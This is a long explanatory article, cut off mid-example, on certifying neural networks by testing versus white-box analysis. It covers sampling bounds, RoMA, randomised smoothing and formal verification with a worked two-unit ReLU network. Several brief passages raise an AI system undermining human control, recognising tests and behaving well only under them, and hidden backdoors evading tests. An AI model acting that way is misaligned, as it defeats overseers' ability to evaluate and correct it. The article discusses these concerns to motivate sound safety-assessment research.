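# Whether neural networks can be certified without black-box testing

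## What certification, black-box testing and white-box analysis mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on example data. Engineers use neural networks in driver assistance, medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance, where someone may have to certify them before use. A certificate is a documented claim that a given network meets a stated requirement, with evidence that a third party can check. The usual evidence comes from black-box testing, in which the tester runs the network on many inputs and judges it only by its outputs. Some researchers hope to get the evidence from the weights instead, by calculation or proof. Whether that can work is mostly a question of mathematics and how much computation it requires. The terms "white-box" and "certified" can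 be confusing because each has more than one meaning.

### What a neural network computes

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, defines a network as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and then applies a simple function, the activation function, to each result separately. Each number this produces is the activation of one unit, or neuron. A common activation function is ReLU, defined as max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

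ReLU makes the network piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the output is a straight-line function of the inputs, and the slope changes only where some unit switches. A network with two inputs, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output is enough to show this:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The hidden units come from a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey. The weights here are all 1 or −1 and the biases are zero. For the input (1, 0.5) the hidden units take the values 1.5 and 0.5, so y = 2. There are four cases in all:

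| Active hidden units | Where this happens | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| both | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2·x1 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | x1 − x2 |
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |

A person can check four cases by hand, but a network with k hidden units can have up to 2^k cases, which is a large part of why proofs about real networks take so much computation.

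### What a certificate has to contain

*What is certification?* (International Accreditation Forum, 2021) uses the general definition from the standard ISO/IEC 17000, which is "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Attestation means issuing a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated", in the standard's wording as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. According to a note to the definition, the statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee. A product can therefore be certified only if there are specified requirements and a demonstration that the product meets them.

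For a network, the requirement is written as a specification, which states precisely which inputs it covers and which outputs are acceptable for them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write it as a precondition and a postcondition. Every input that satisfies the precondition must produce an output that satisfies the postcondition. For the small network above, one specification would be "whenever x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, y is at most 3". A more realistic example comes from *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017), which studies a network that reads 84 numbers about a car and its surroundings on a highway and suggests how the car should move. The specification is that the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left if there is a vehicle on the car's left. Cheng and colleagues describe certification as requiring both that the specification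 is correct and that the implementation satisfies it.

A certificate must also identify what it covers. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the part of the EU's AI Act that deals with third-party assessment, a certificate must give the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for its validity, and the data needed to identify the system. The provider must report any later change that could affect compliance to the body that issued the certificate. For a network, the natural thing to identify is one fixed set of weights, because a certificate for one network may be a poor guide to another trained on the same data. Cheng and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on the same data and computed, for five of them, the largest sideways velocity that each could output with a vehicle on the left. The results ranged from about 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second.

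### Three strengths of claim

The strongest evidence is a proof that the specification holds for every input it covers. Formal verification uses algorithms to search for such proofs. A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A certifier needs soundness but not completeness, since an incomplete method sometimes just returns "unknown".

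A weaker claim bounds the probability of failure at a stated level of confidence, for instance "with 95% confidence, fewer than one input in a thousand fails". Such claims normally come from running the network on randomly sampled inputs. They do not identify which inputs fail, and they apply only to the distribution from which the tester drew the sample.

An estimate with no guarantee is weaker still. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain layered network described above.) The paper proves a theorem about the size of the error, averaged over networks with randomly drawn weights. The estimate for a particular network is therefore probably close, but it could be far off.

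*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to measure how far someone can alter an image before the network's answer becomes wrong. Formal verification gives a lower bound on that distance, meaning that no smaller alteration can make the answer wrong. Statistical verification gives a probability. Adversarial testing, in which the tester searches for an alteration that causes an error, gives only an upper bound, because a successful attack shows that the smallest such alteration is no larger than the one used. A failed attack shows very little, since a better one might have succeeded.

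### Two meanings of "white-box"

In writing on audits, "white-box" describes what the auditor can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, look at outputs), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the network further). It puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Two other papers also include the weights in white-box access but differ on what else it covers: *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code but typically not the data.

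The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, also calls its methods white-box, using the word to describe a way of reasoning. ARC's *Competing with sampling* distinguishes induction from deduction with an example. Suppose a network takes a string of n bits as input, and a rough calculation from its structure puts its average output at 0. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method gives an estimate of about 1, because it treats the hundred inputs as representative. A deductive method (ARC's word is "mechanistic") must give 100/2^n, which is almost zero for large n, because it has no structural reason to extend the hundred results to the other inputs. Even if the output is always 1, the deductive method may give that answer only with an explanation of why.

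The deductive answer in this example may be much worse than the inductive one. Deduction therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it removes the assumption that unseen inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is that a method is probably deductive if it uses no random or pseudorandom sampling.

White-box access is the ability to read a network's weights and internal activations. White-box analysis means deducing conclusions from the weights, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like tested ones. Analysis requires access, but many methods that use this access are still forms of testing.

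Gradient-based attacks are the clearest case. The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input gives the direction in which a small change to the input increases the output fastest, and computing it exactly requires the weights. An attacker follows the gradient towards a failure. The weights help to choose the input, but the attacker still has to check the network's output for that input to see whether it fails. Suppose the small network is required to keep y at or below 1.5. The input (1, 0) violates this requirement, since y = 2 there. But a gradient search that starts from (−0.5, 0) has no direction to follow, because both hidden units are inactive there and the gradient is zero. If the search stops there, it misses the violation at (1, 0).

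Software engineers also use "white-box testing" to mean choosing tests according to which parts of a program they exercise. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to neural networks. Ordinary code coverage is nearly useless there, because every input passes through the same few lines of matrix arithmetic. In most of the networks tested, one random input exercised 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. The paper instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold. Its tool uses gradients to look for inputs that raise this share and also make several similar networks disagree. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. For example, one driving network correctly steered left on a photograph but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it.

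Those failures are real and finding them is valuable, but full neuron coverage can still leave most cases untested. In the small network, the input (1, 0) activates both hidden units, so one test reaches 100% neuron coverage while testing only one of the four cases in the table. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), a paper on testing methods, acknowledges that high coverage does not show that the testing was effective. Covering every combination of active and inactive units would be more meaningful, but Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

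A method can also reason inductively without running the network. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Unterthiner and colleagues that simple statistics of a trained network's weights predict its performance with an R² of at least 0.98, using no input data. Such a predictor is fitted to other networks, so it is reliable only if the new network follows the same pattern. Induction therefore remains a problem for a certifier, because the network that should fail certification may be the one that breaks the pattern.

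### Readable weights and understood weights

Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can trace every step of its computation down to the last bit and reproduce it, so the network is not literally a black box, though people often call it one. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a certification proposal from the inspection company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz, argues this at length. Customers of an online service do face a black box, but only because the provider restricts access. The proposal also argues that certifying a true black box would be impossible, since an examiner could be sure of its behaviour only after trying every possible input.

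It seems right that nothing in a network is hidden from its holder, but certification follows from this less directly than it may appear. Winter and colleagues require a network to meet minimum performance requirements "in a statistically significant fashion", and showing that it does takes evidence from testing. Their white box lets an examiner inspect the network's internals, but most of the assurance about its behaviour still comes from data.

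Being able to read the weights is also far from understanding them. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that every weight and operation is available after training, yet nobody can give a compact account of how the trained network works. Kwiatkowska and Zhang are referring to this opacity when they, too, call networks black boxes. Finding one explanation is not enough either, because several different mechanisms can explain the same behaviour and fit the causal evidence, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on reverse-engineering networks. The review also reports that the field has not settled what counts as understanding a network.

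This opacity is a bigger problem for white-box analysis if a human has to understand the network. A verification algorithm needs only the weights, a specification and enough computing time, not insight into what a neuron represents. ARC likewise expects that a full explanation of a network could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, and wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use it. So opaque networks might still be certified from their weights, but the computation required may not be feasible.

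### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The claim that white-box analysis can replace black-box testing has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, analysis supplies all the evidence about a network's behaviour needed to certify it, so nobody has to run the network. In the weak form, analysis replaces only some of the tests.

The weak form is true at least for tiny networks. In the example, checking four cases settles whether y stays below 3 on the whole square of inputs, so a million test runs would add nothing. How many tests analysis can replace for deployed networks is still an open question. The strong form is much harder to establish, because it fails if even one essential requirement can be supported only by test runs.

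Few people defend the strong form outright. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, since there are far too many possible inputs to try and tests have missed backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). But they want white-box methods in addition to queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, on the ground that outputs are concrete evidence of how the specific system behaves in practice. That is a serious objection to the strong form, because a test runs the deployed system itself, while a proof covers a mathematical description of it. It is less serious for the weak form, since a test gives such direct evidence only about the inputs the auditor tried.

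Cheng and colleagues came closer to the strong form in 2017. They proposed adapting safety standards so that formal analysis replaces coverage-based testing as the evidence of correctness. However, they offered only "best effort" claims against a partly incomplete specification, and they added a separate check of the training data because the data contain the unwritten part of the specification.

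ARC is motivated by questions that may be impossible to answer by testing, such as whether a highly capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Such a system might recognise an artificial test and behave well in it. But ARC let contestants use sampling in its White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest launched in 2026 to estimate the average output of random networks. It also described good white-box estimates for trained networks as a hard problem "even for tiny models".

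## What testing from samples can certify

Running a network on random inputs can support a certificate that limits its probability of failure, and how low the limit can go depends mostly on the number of tests. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet. It then passes n independent random tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely, and the tester can work out the value of p at which the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

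(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

Because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion tests. 95% confidence means that the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, so the same limit takes only about 50% more tests.

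If some tests fail, the tester looks for the value of p at which seeing so few failures would have had a 5% chance. For rare failures this gives:

| Failures in n tests | 95% upper limit on p | Tests needed for a limit of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 billion |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 billion |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 billion |

A few failures therefore don't invalidate the claim, as long as the tester chose n beforehand and nobody changes the network. But engineers will usually want to fix what went wrong, and retraining changes the weights. The earlier tests were then of a different network, so strictly the count restarts from zero.

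### What the bound assumes

The derivation doesn't use the network's size or design, so the bound is the same for a network with ten weights as for one with a trillion. The bound does depend on assumptions about the tests.

The test samples must be independent. A thousand consecutive video frames of one street are closer to a single test than to a thousand. The samples must also come from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive in use, and the limit on the failure rate applies only to the average over that distribution. A network can meet a limit of one failure in a thousand and still fail every time in some situation that makes up one input in ten thousand.

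The network must also behave the same under test as it does in use, which is doubtful for a language model that can detect a test. Each output must also be checked for correctness, and checking three billion outputs requires an automatic method, which may be harder to build than the network.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest failure rates

Safety engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were common. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10^-9. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is not enough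 to estimate the failure rate well.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the arithmetic, such as extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. Continuing that trend, they calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

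Certifying a redundant system requires measuring how often its programs fail together, which is as hard as the original problem. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, the vote goes wrong on about three inputs in 10^12. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Two versions might produce a shared error only once in 10^7 hours, and a century of testing would most likely show none. The same doubt seems to apply to neural networks trained on the same data, because the shared data gives them an obvious reason to make the same mistakes.

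As an exception, the paper finds that testing is feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This exception matters more now than it did then because neural networks often run much faster than real time and many copies can run in parallel. The flight system above, at ten inputs a second, needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, which by the 3/n rule means about 10^15 clean tests. Ten thousand processors that each check a thousand inputs a second would finish in about three and a half years, which is expensive but not absurd. However, no one has 10^15 independent inputs recorded from real flights. A simulator would have to generate them, and the resulting limit on the failure probability would then apply to the simulator's inputs.

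RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the best-known figures for driverless cars. It uses the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/n rule with miles in place of tests. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers on those measures.

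In December 2025, Derek Jones objected on a system-safety mailing list to the assumption of only 100 cars, and called the 400-year figure silly. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and the 275 million miles in under six months. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND calculation is meant to establish whether a car is safe enough to allow mass operation, whereas a fleet of 100,000 is already in mass operation. Aviation regulators can see in retrospect that most airliners have had low accident rates, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will too.

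I think of these as answers to different questions, and both seem right.

A large fleet can supply strong evidence about software that stays unchanged, but only after the public has carried the risk.

### What earlier evidence can add

Anyone certifying a system knows more about it than its test record. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini therefore treated testing as a way to update a prior belief, and asked how much more confident an assessor should be after seeing the system run without accident. Strigini recalls that for airliners, the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to the assessor's existing confidence in an accident rate of 10^-9 per hour.

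For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a network's failure probability is 10^-9, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 10^-7. A network with the higher failure probability would pass a million tests about 90% of the time, so a million passes reduce the assessor's doubt only from 10% to about 9%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 24 million passes. If the higher probability were 10^-5 instead, a million passes would almost eliminate the doubt.

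Running n tests can rule out failure rates well above 1/n but provides almost no evidence against lower ones. Evidence from before testing reduces the number of tests needed if it rules out rates that are too high to accept but too low for the tests to rule out, for example by showing that any fault of a certain kind would cause frequent failures. Analysis of the weights might do that for some faults, which would make it valuable even to a certifier who still relies on tests. But the assessor has to justify any prior based on this evidence, and a certificate that uses a strong prior with weak support still depends on an unsupported claim.

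### Checking a threshold by sampling

Many requirements are much less strict than one in a billion, and sampling works well for those. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, a tool that decides whether the fraction of inputs with some property is at most a chosen threshold. The property can be a failure, such as the network changing its answer. The user also sets a margin and a confidence level. The tool answers "yes" if the true fraction is below the threshold and "no" if it exceeds the threshold by more than the margin, in each case with at least the chosen confidence. Guarantees of this form are called PAC (probably approximately correct).

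Baluta and colleagues call the method sound, but in a weaker sense than for a proof method, because a "yes" can be wrong with a small, known probability. The method assumes only that the tester can draw independent samples from the chosen distribution.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on the margin. With a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and a 1% error probability, the simplest approach takes over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours of processor time for a large image network. PROVERO adjusts its precision as it runs, since a fraction far from the threshold doesn't need a fine measurement, and it can handle large networks within an hour.

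One use of sampling is to measure adversarial density, the fraction of inputs near a given image that the network gets wrong. This differs from the distance to the nearest error, since a network may have one error very close to the image and almost none elsewhere, or many errors slightly further out. An attacker cares about the nearest error, but random noise is more likely to cause an error when there are many.

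### The case for statistical certificates

Despite the infeasibility argument, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes black-box certification as the instrument that AI regulation lacks. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must tolerate. The developer then estimates an upper bound on the failure probability by sampling, and the network passes only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. Separating these stages is a strength because someone must state the acceptable risk publicly before anyone sees the results.

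Traditional software certification relies on source code review, control-flow analysis and proofs of correctness. Levy and Perl think these are unavailable for neural networks because they require access to the program and the ability to interpret it. Commercial developers rarely give access, and a network's safety-relevant behaviour is spread over weight matrices that "resist structural analysis". They add that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The access problem is legal and commercial, and a certifier with enough authority could solve it by demanding the weights. Interpretation matters less for a proof algorithm than for a human reviewer. The serious part of the objection is therefore the amount of computation that formal verification requires.

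Their second stage uses a method called RoMA, which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed to get round the 3/n bound. It works on one input at a time:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the input at random (1,000 in the main experiments) and run the network on each.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation (Box-Cox) that often makes skewed data normal, and test again. If the scores still aren't normal, stop and report failure.
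4. Fit a normal curve and read off the probability that a wrong label's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 60%.

In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The 60% threshold lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of about 96%.

The fitted curve lets RoMA report failure probabilities far below 3/n, but it is also the method's weak point. A thousand samples contain hardly any information about events rarer than one in a thousand, so a normality test can't confirm that the curve is accurate in the tail. If the real tail is fatter than the normal one, RoMA will underestimate the probability of failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge a related danger, that sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures and so certify an unsafe system.

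The assumption also often fails. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Levy and Katz found normally distributed scores for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA gave an answer for about 90% of the images in one experiment and 82% of the cases in another. The average probability of a confident error ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats, which is useful to a certifier who cares more about some categories than others.

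RoMA is meant for accidental disturbances such as a scratched lens, and Wang and colleagues likewise treat robustness to accidental corruption as separate from robustness to attack. But these experiments altered the images with uniform random noise, which doesn't look much like a scratch.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, estimate a score for a whole category by averaging the scores of a sample of its images. They tested 100 images per category on a network with about 800,000 weights. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, with an error margin of five percentage points, more than ten times the largest difference between categories. The method also skips images that the network gets wrong before any alteration. This network's ordinary accuracy was 93.7%, so the scores leave out its most common errors.

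The error margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true value. If the scores are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n scores is too high by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For 100 images and a margin of 0.05, this limit is 61%, which gives no assurance. The paper gets chances below 0.16% by assuming that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their mean, so the error bound also depends on an assumption about the distribution.

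Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, checked RoMA's accuracy against Exact Count, an algorithm that divides up the input space and calculates the exact fraction of failures. On six small artificial networks, the two agreed to within one percentage point. But those networks failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs, so the comparison didn't test rare failures. On the study's five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA finished each in under 16 minutes, with scores between 97% and 99%. Exact Count ran out of time after 24 hours on all five, so there are no exact results to check those scores against.

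In the same study, researchers applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. With typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the 94.61% and 93.84% that the researchers found by trying every possible typing error. The method can therefore be accurate even when its guarantee doesn't hold, which is useful to an engineer comparing two models but less useful to a certifier.

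These results are far from the target in *Bounding the Black Box*, whose worked example is an automatic braking system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 per hour. The example divides that risk between glare, lens damage and sensor noise, but includes no measurements. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance. For scores between 0 and 1, a margin of 10^-9 and 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10^18 images. The simple bound would require 4.6 billion tests without a failure, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is very conservative. Statistical certificates look practical for failure rates around one in a thousand, or somewhat lower with a large testing budget. Certifying a rate of one in a billion requires either an impossibly large sample or trust in the tail of a fitted curve.

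### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can do better if the tester can change the network. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one and guarantees that no small change to a given input, even one an attacker chooses, can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and gives the label that the original network would choose most often over all such noisy copies. Call the probability of the most common label pA and that of the runner-up pB. The theorem states that the answer stays the same for every change to the input of length less than

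R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Length here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Since pB can be at most 1 − pA, replacing it with that maximum gives a simpler and slightly weaker version, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The most common label loses probability fastest if the original network has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its probability then drops from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). This stays above one half, so the label still wins, as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). Because this is the worst case, the simpler version of the guarantee holds whatever the network looks like inside.

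Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the standard procedure estimates it from samples. It runs the network on about 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then on 100,000 new copies to find a lower limit for pA with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is below one half, the procedure abstains. If σ is 0.5 and the label comes up for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15.

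Even if all 100,000 copies give the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because the tester can't rule out a failure probability of 6.9/n (the 99.9% confidence version of the 3/n bound). A radius of 6σ would take about seven billion copies. Ruling out very small failure probabilities again takes a very large number of samples, but this matters less here because moderate probabilities already give a useful radius.

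Smoothing combines testing with proof. Like a black-box test, it needs no access to the weights and relies on counting outputs. But a theorem, rather than a statistical pattern, extends the result from the tested inputs to every input within the radius, including those an attacker would pick. The sampling step also avoids the usual worry about the input distribution, because the tester chooses the noise and can sample from it exactly. The only remaining uncertainty is in one number estimated from the samples, with a known chance of error.

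The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that classifier, which runs the network many times for each decision. The guarantee covers changes to one particular input, and a stable answer can still be wrong. Baluta and colleagues point out that, of two networks, the one with fewer errors overall around an input is the better candidate for smoothing, even if its nearest error is closer.

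Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was both correct and certifiably stable within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had raised that share to 71% by using an existing image-generation model to remove the noise before a standard classifier processes the image, as described in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. These guarantees cover networks far larger than the ones Exact Count could not handle.

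The radius is small, though. An ImageNet picture typically enters the network as about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5 could alter one number by half its range, but spread evenly, it moves each number by only about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A slightly darker photograph, like the one that made the driving network in *DeepXplore* steer towards a guardrail, can easily lie outside the radius.

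## How a property is proved for every input

Unlike randomised smoothing, formal verification applies to the original network and needs no samples. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a specification, and returns a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown", which often means that it ran out of time.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so allowing each pixel just two brightness values gives 2^784 images to check. Verifiers avoid checking inputs one by one by calculating with whole sets of them at once.

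The small network from the beginning computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2. Suppose x1 and x2 can each take any value from −1 to 1, and y must be at most 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2, so the requirement holds, but not every method can prove it.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each number through the network, one layer at a time:

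x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2
h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 2
y lies between 0 and 4

An upper bound of 4 neither proves nor disproves that y stays below 2.5, so the answer is "unknown". The method is sound, because the intervals always contain every value the network can produce, but it is incomplete. It takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

Intervals lose precision because they ignore how the values in a layer are related. Here h1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. The intervals don't capture this because they bound each unit separately, even though both depend on the same x2. In a deep network this imprecision grows from layer to layer.

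### Linear bounds

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, keep track of shared inputs by bounding each activation with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose the input z to a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Only a unit whose input can have either sign, which researchers call unstable, needs an approximation:

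α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so the upper line is 0.5·z + 1:

h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1
h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1
y = h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. DeepPoly's worked example has the same two units and gives the same bound for their sum. In a deeper network, the method repeats the substitution layer by layer back to the inputs, so terms may cancel at each step.

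A bound of 3 is still too high, so the answer is again "unknown". The method is sound but incomplete, and its bound is loose because of the gap between the ReLU curve and its upper line. At the input (1, 0), for example, each hidden unit has the value 1, but its upper line gives 1.5.

The slope α makes no difference here, because y adds the two units and its upper bound uses only the upper lines. If the output were h1 − h2, its upper bound would need a lower line for h2. A slope of 1 would then give a bound of 3, while a slope of 0 would give 2, the exact maximum. DeepPoly always picks whichever of these two slopes leaves the smaller area between the lines. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the adjustment can stop at any point.

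Linear bounds can also prove properties other than robustness to small changes in each pixel. Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove that a digit classifier keeps its answer when the image is rotated. Bounding the full range of angles at once was too imprecise, so they divided it into small ranges and proved the property for each.

### Splitting on a unit's sign

The gap between curve and line disappears if the verifier knows the sign of z. Branch and bound uses this fact. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into one case where z is negative and one where it is positive, and calculates new bounds for each. In the example, it might split on h1 first:

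1. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
2. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2 exactly, but h2 still needs its upper line. That gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can be as high as 3, so the verifier splits this case on h2.
   - If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
   - If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2.

The maximum of y is 2 in every case, which proves that y never exceeds 2.5. The network outputs 2 at (1, 0), so the bound is now exact. If the requirement had been that y is at most 1.5, the same search would have found the counterexample (1, 0).

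The network has four combinations of active and inactive units, but the proof needed only three final cases because one bound covered two of the combinations. In larger networks, whether the verifier can finish depends almost entirely on savings like this. For ReLU networks the method is complete as well as sound, since nothing is left to approximate once the verifier has split on every unstable unit. But the number of cases can double with each split, so in practice the verifier may run out of time.

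How much it saves depends heavily on which unit it splits first, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) emphasises. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe one common rule, which is to quickly estimate how much each split would improve the bound and choose the split with the largest estimate.

Some verifiers split the input ranges instead. In the example, restricting x1 to between 0 and 1 lowers the linear bound to 2.67, and restricting it further, to between 0.5 and 1, lowers the bound to 2.4. The bounds on the other pieces are even smaller, so this also proves the requirement. But halving the ranges could never prove the stricter requirement that y is at most 2, because the piece containing the corner (1, 1) always includes inputs on both sides of x1 = x2. h2 therefore remains unstable there, and the bound stays slightly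 above 2. Splitting input ranges makes the most sense for networks with few inputs.

### Exact encodings

A verifier can also describe the ReLU function exactly and pass the problem to a solver. One kind of solver handles mixed-integer linear programs, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write out this encoding for a network with the same first layer as the example. Each unstable unit gets a switch d, which must be 0 or 1. With z = x1 + x2, the constraints for h1 are:

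h1 ≥ 0
h1 ≥ z
h1 ≤ 2·d
h1 ≤ z + 2·(1 − d)

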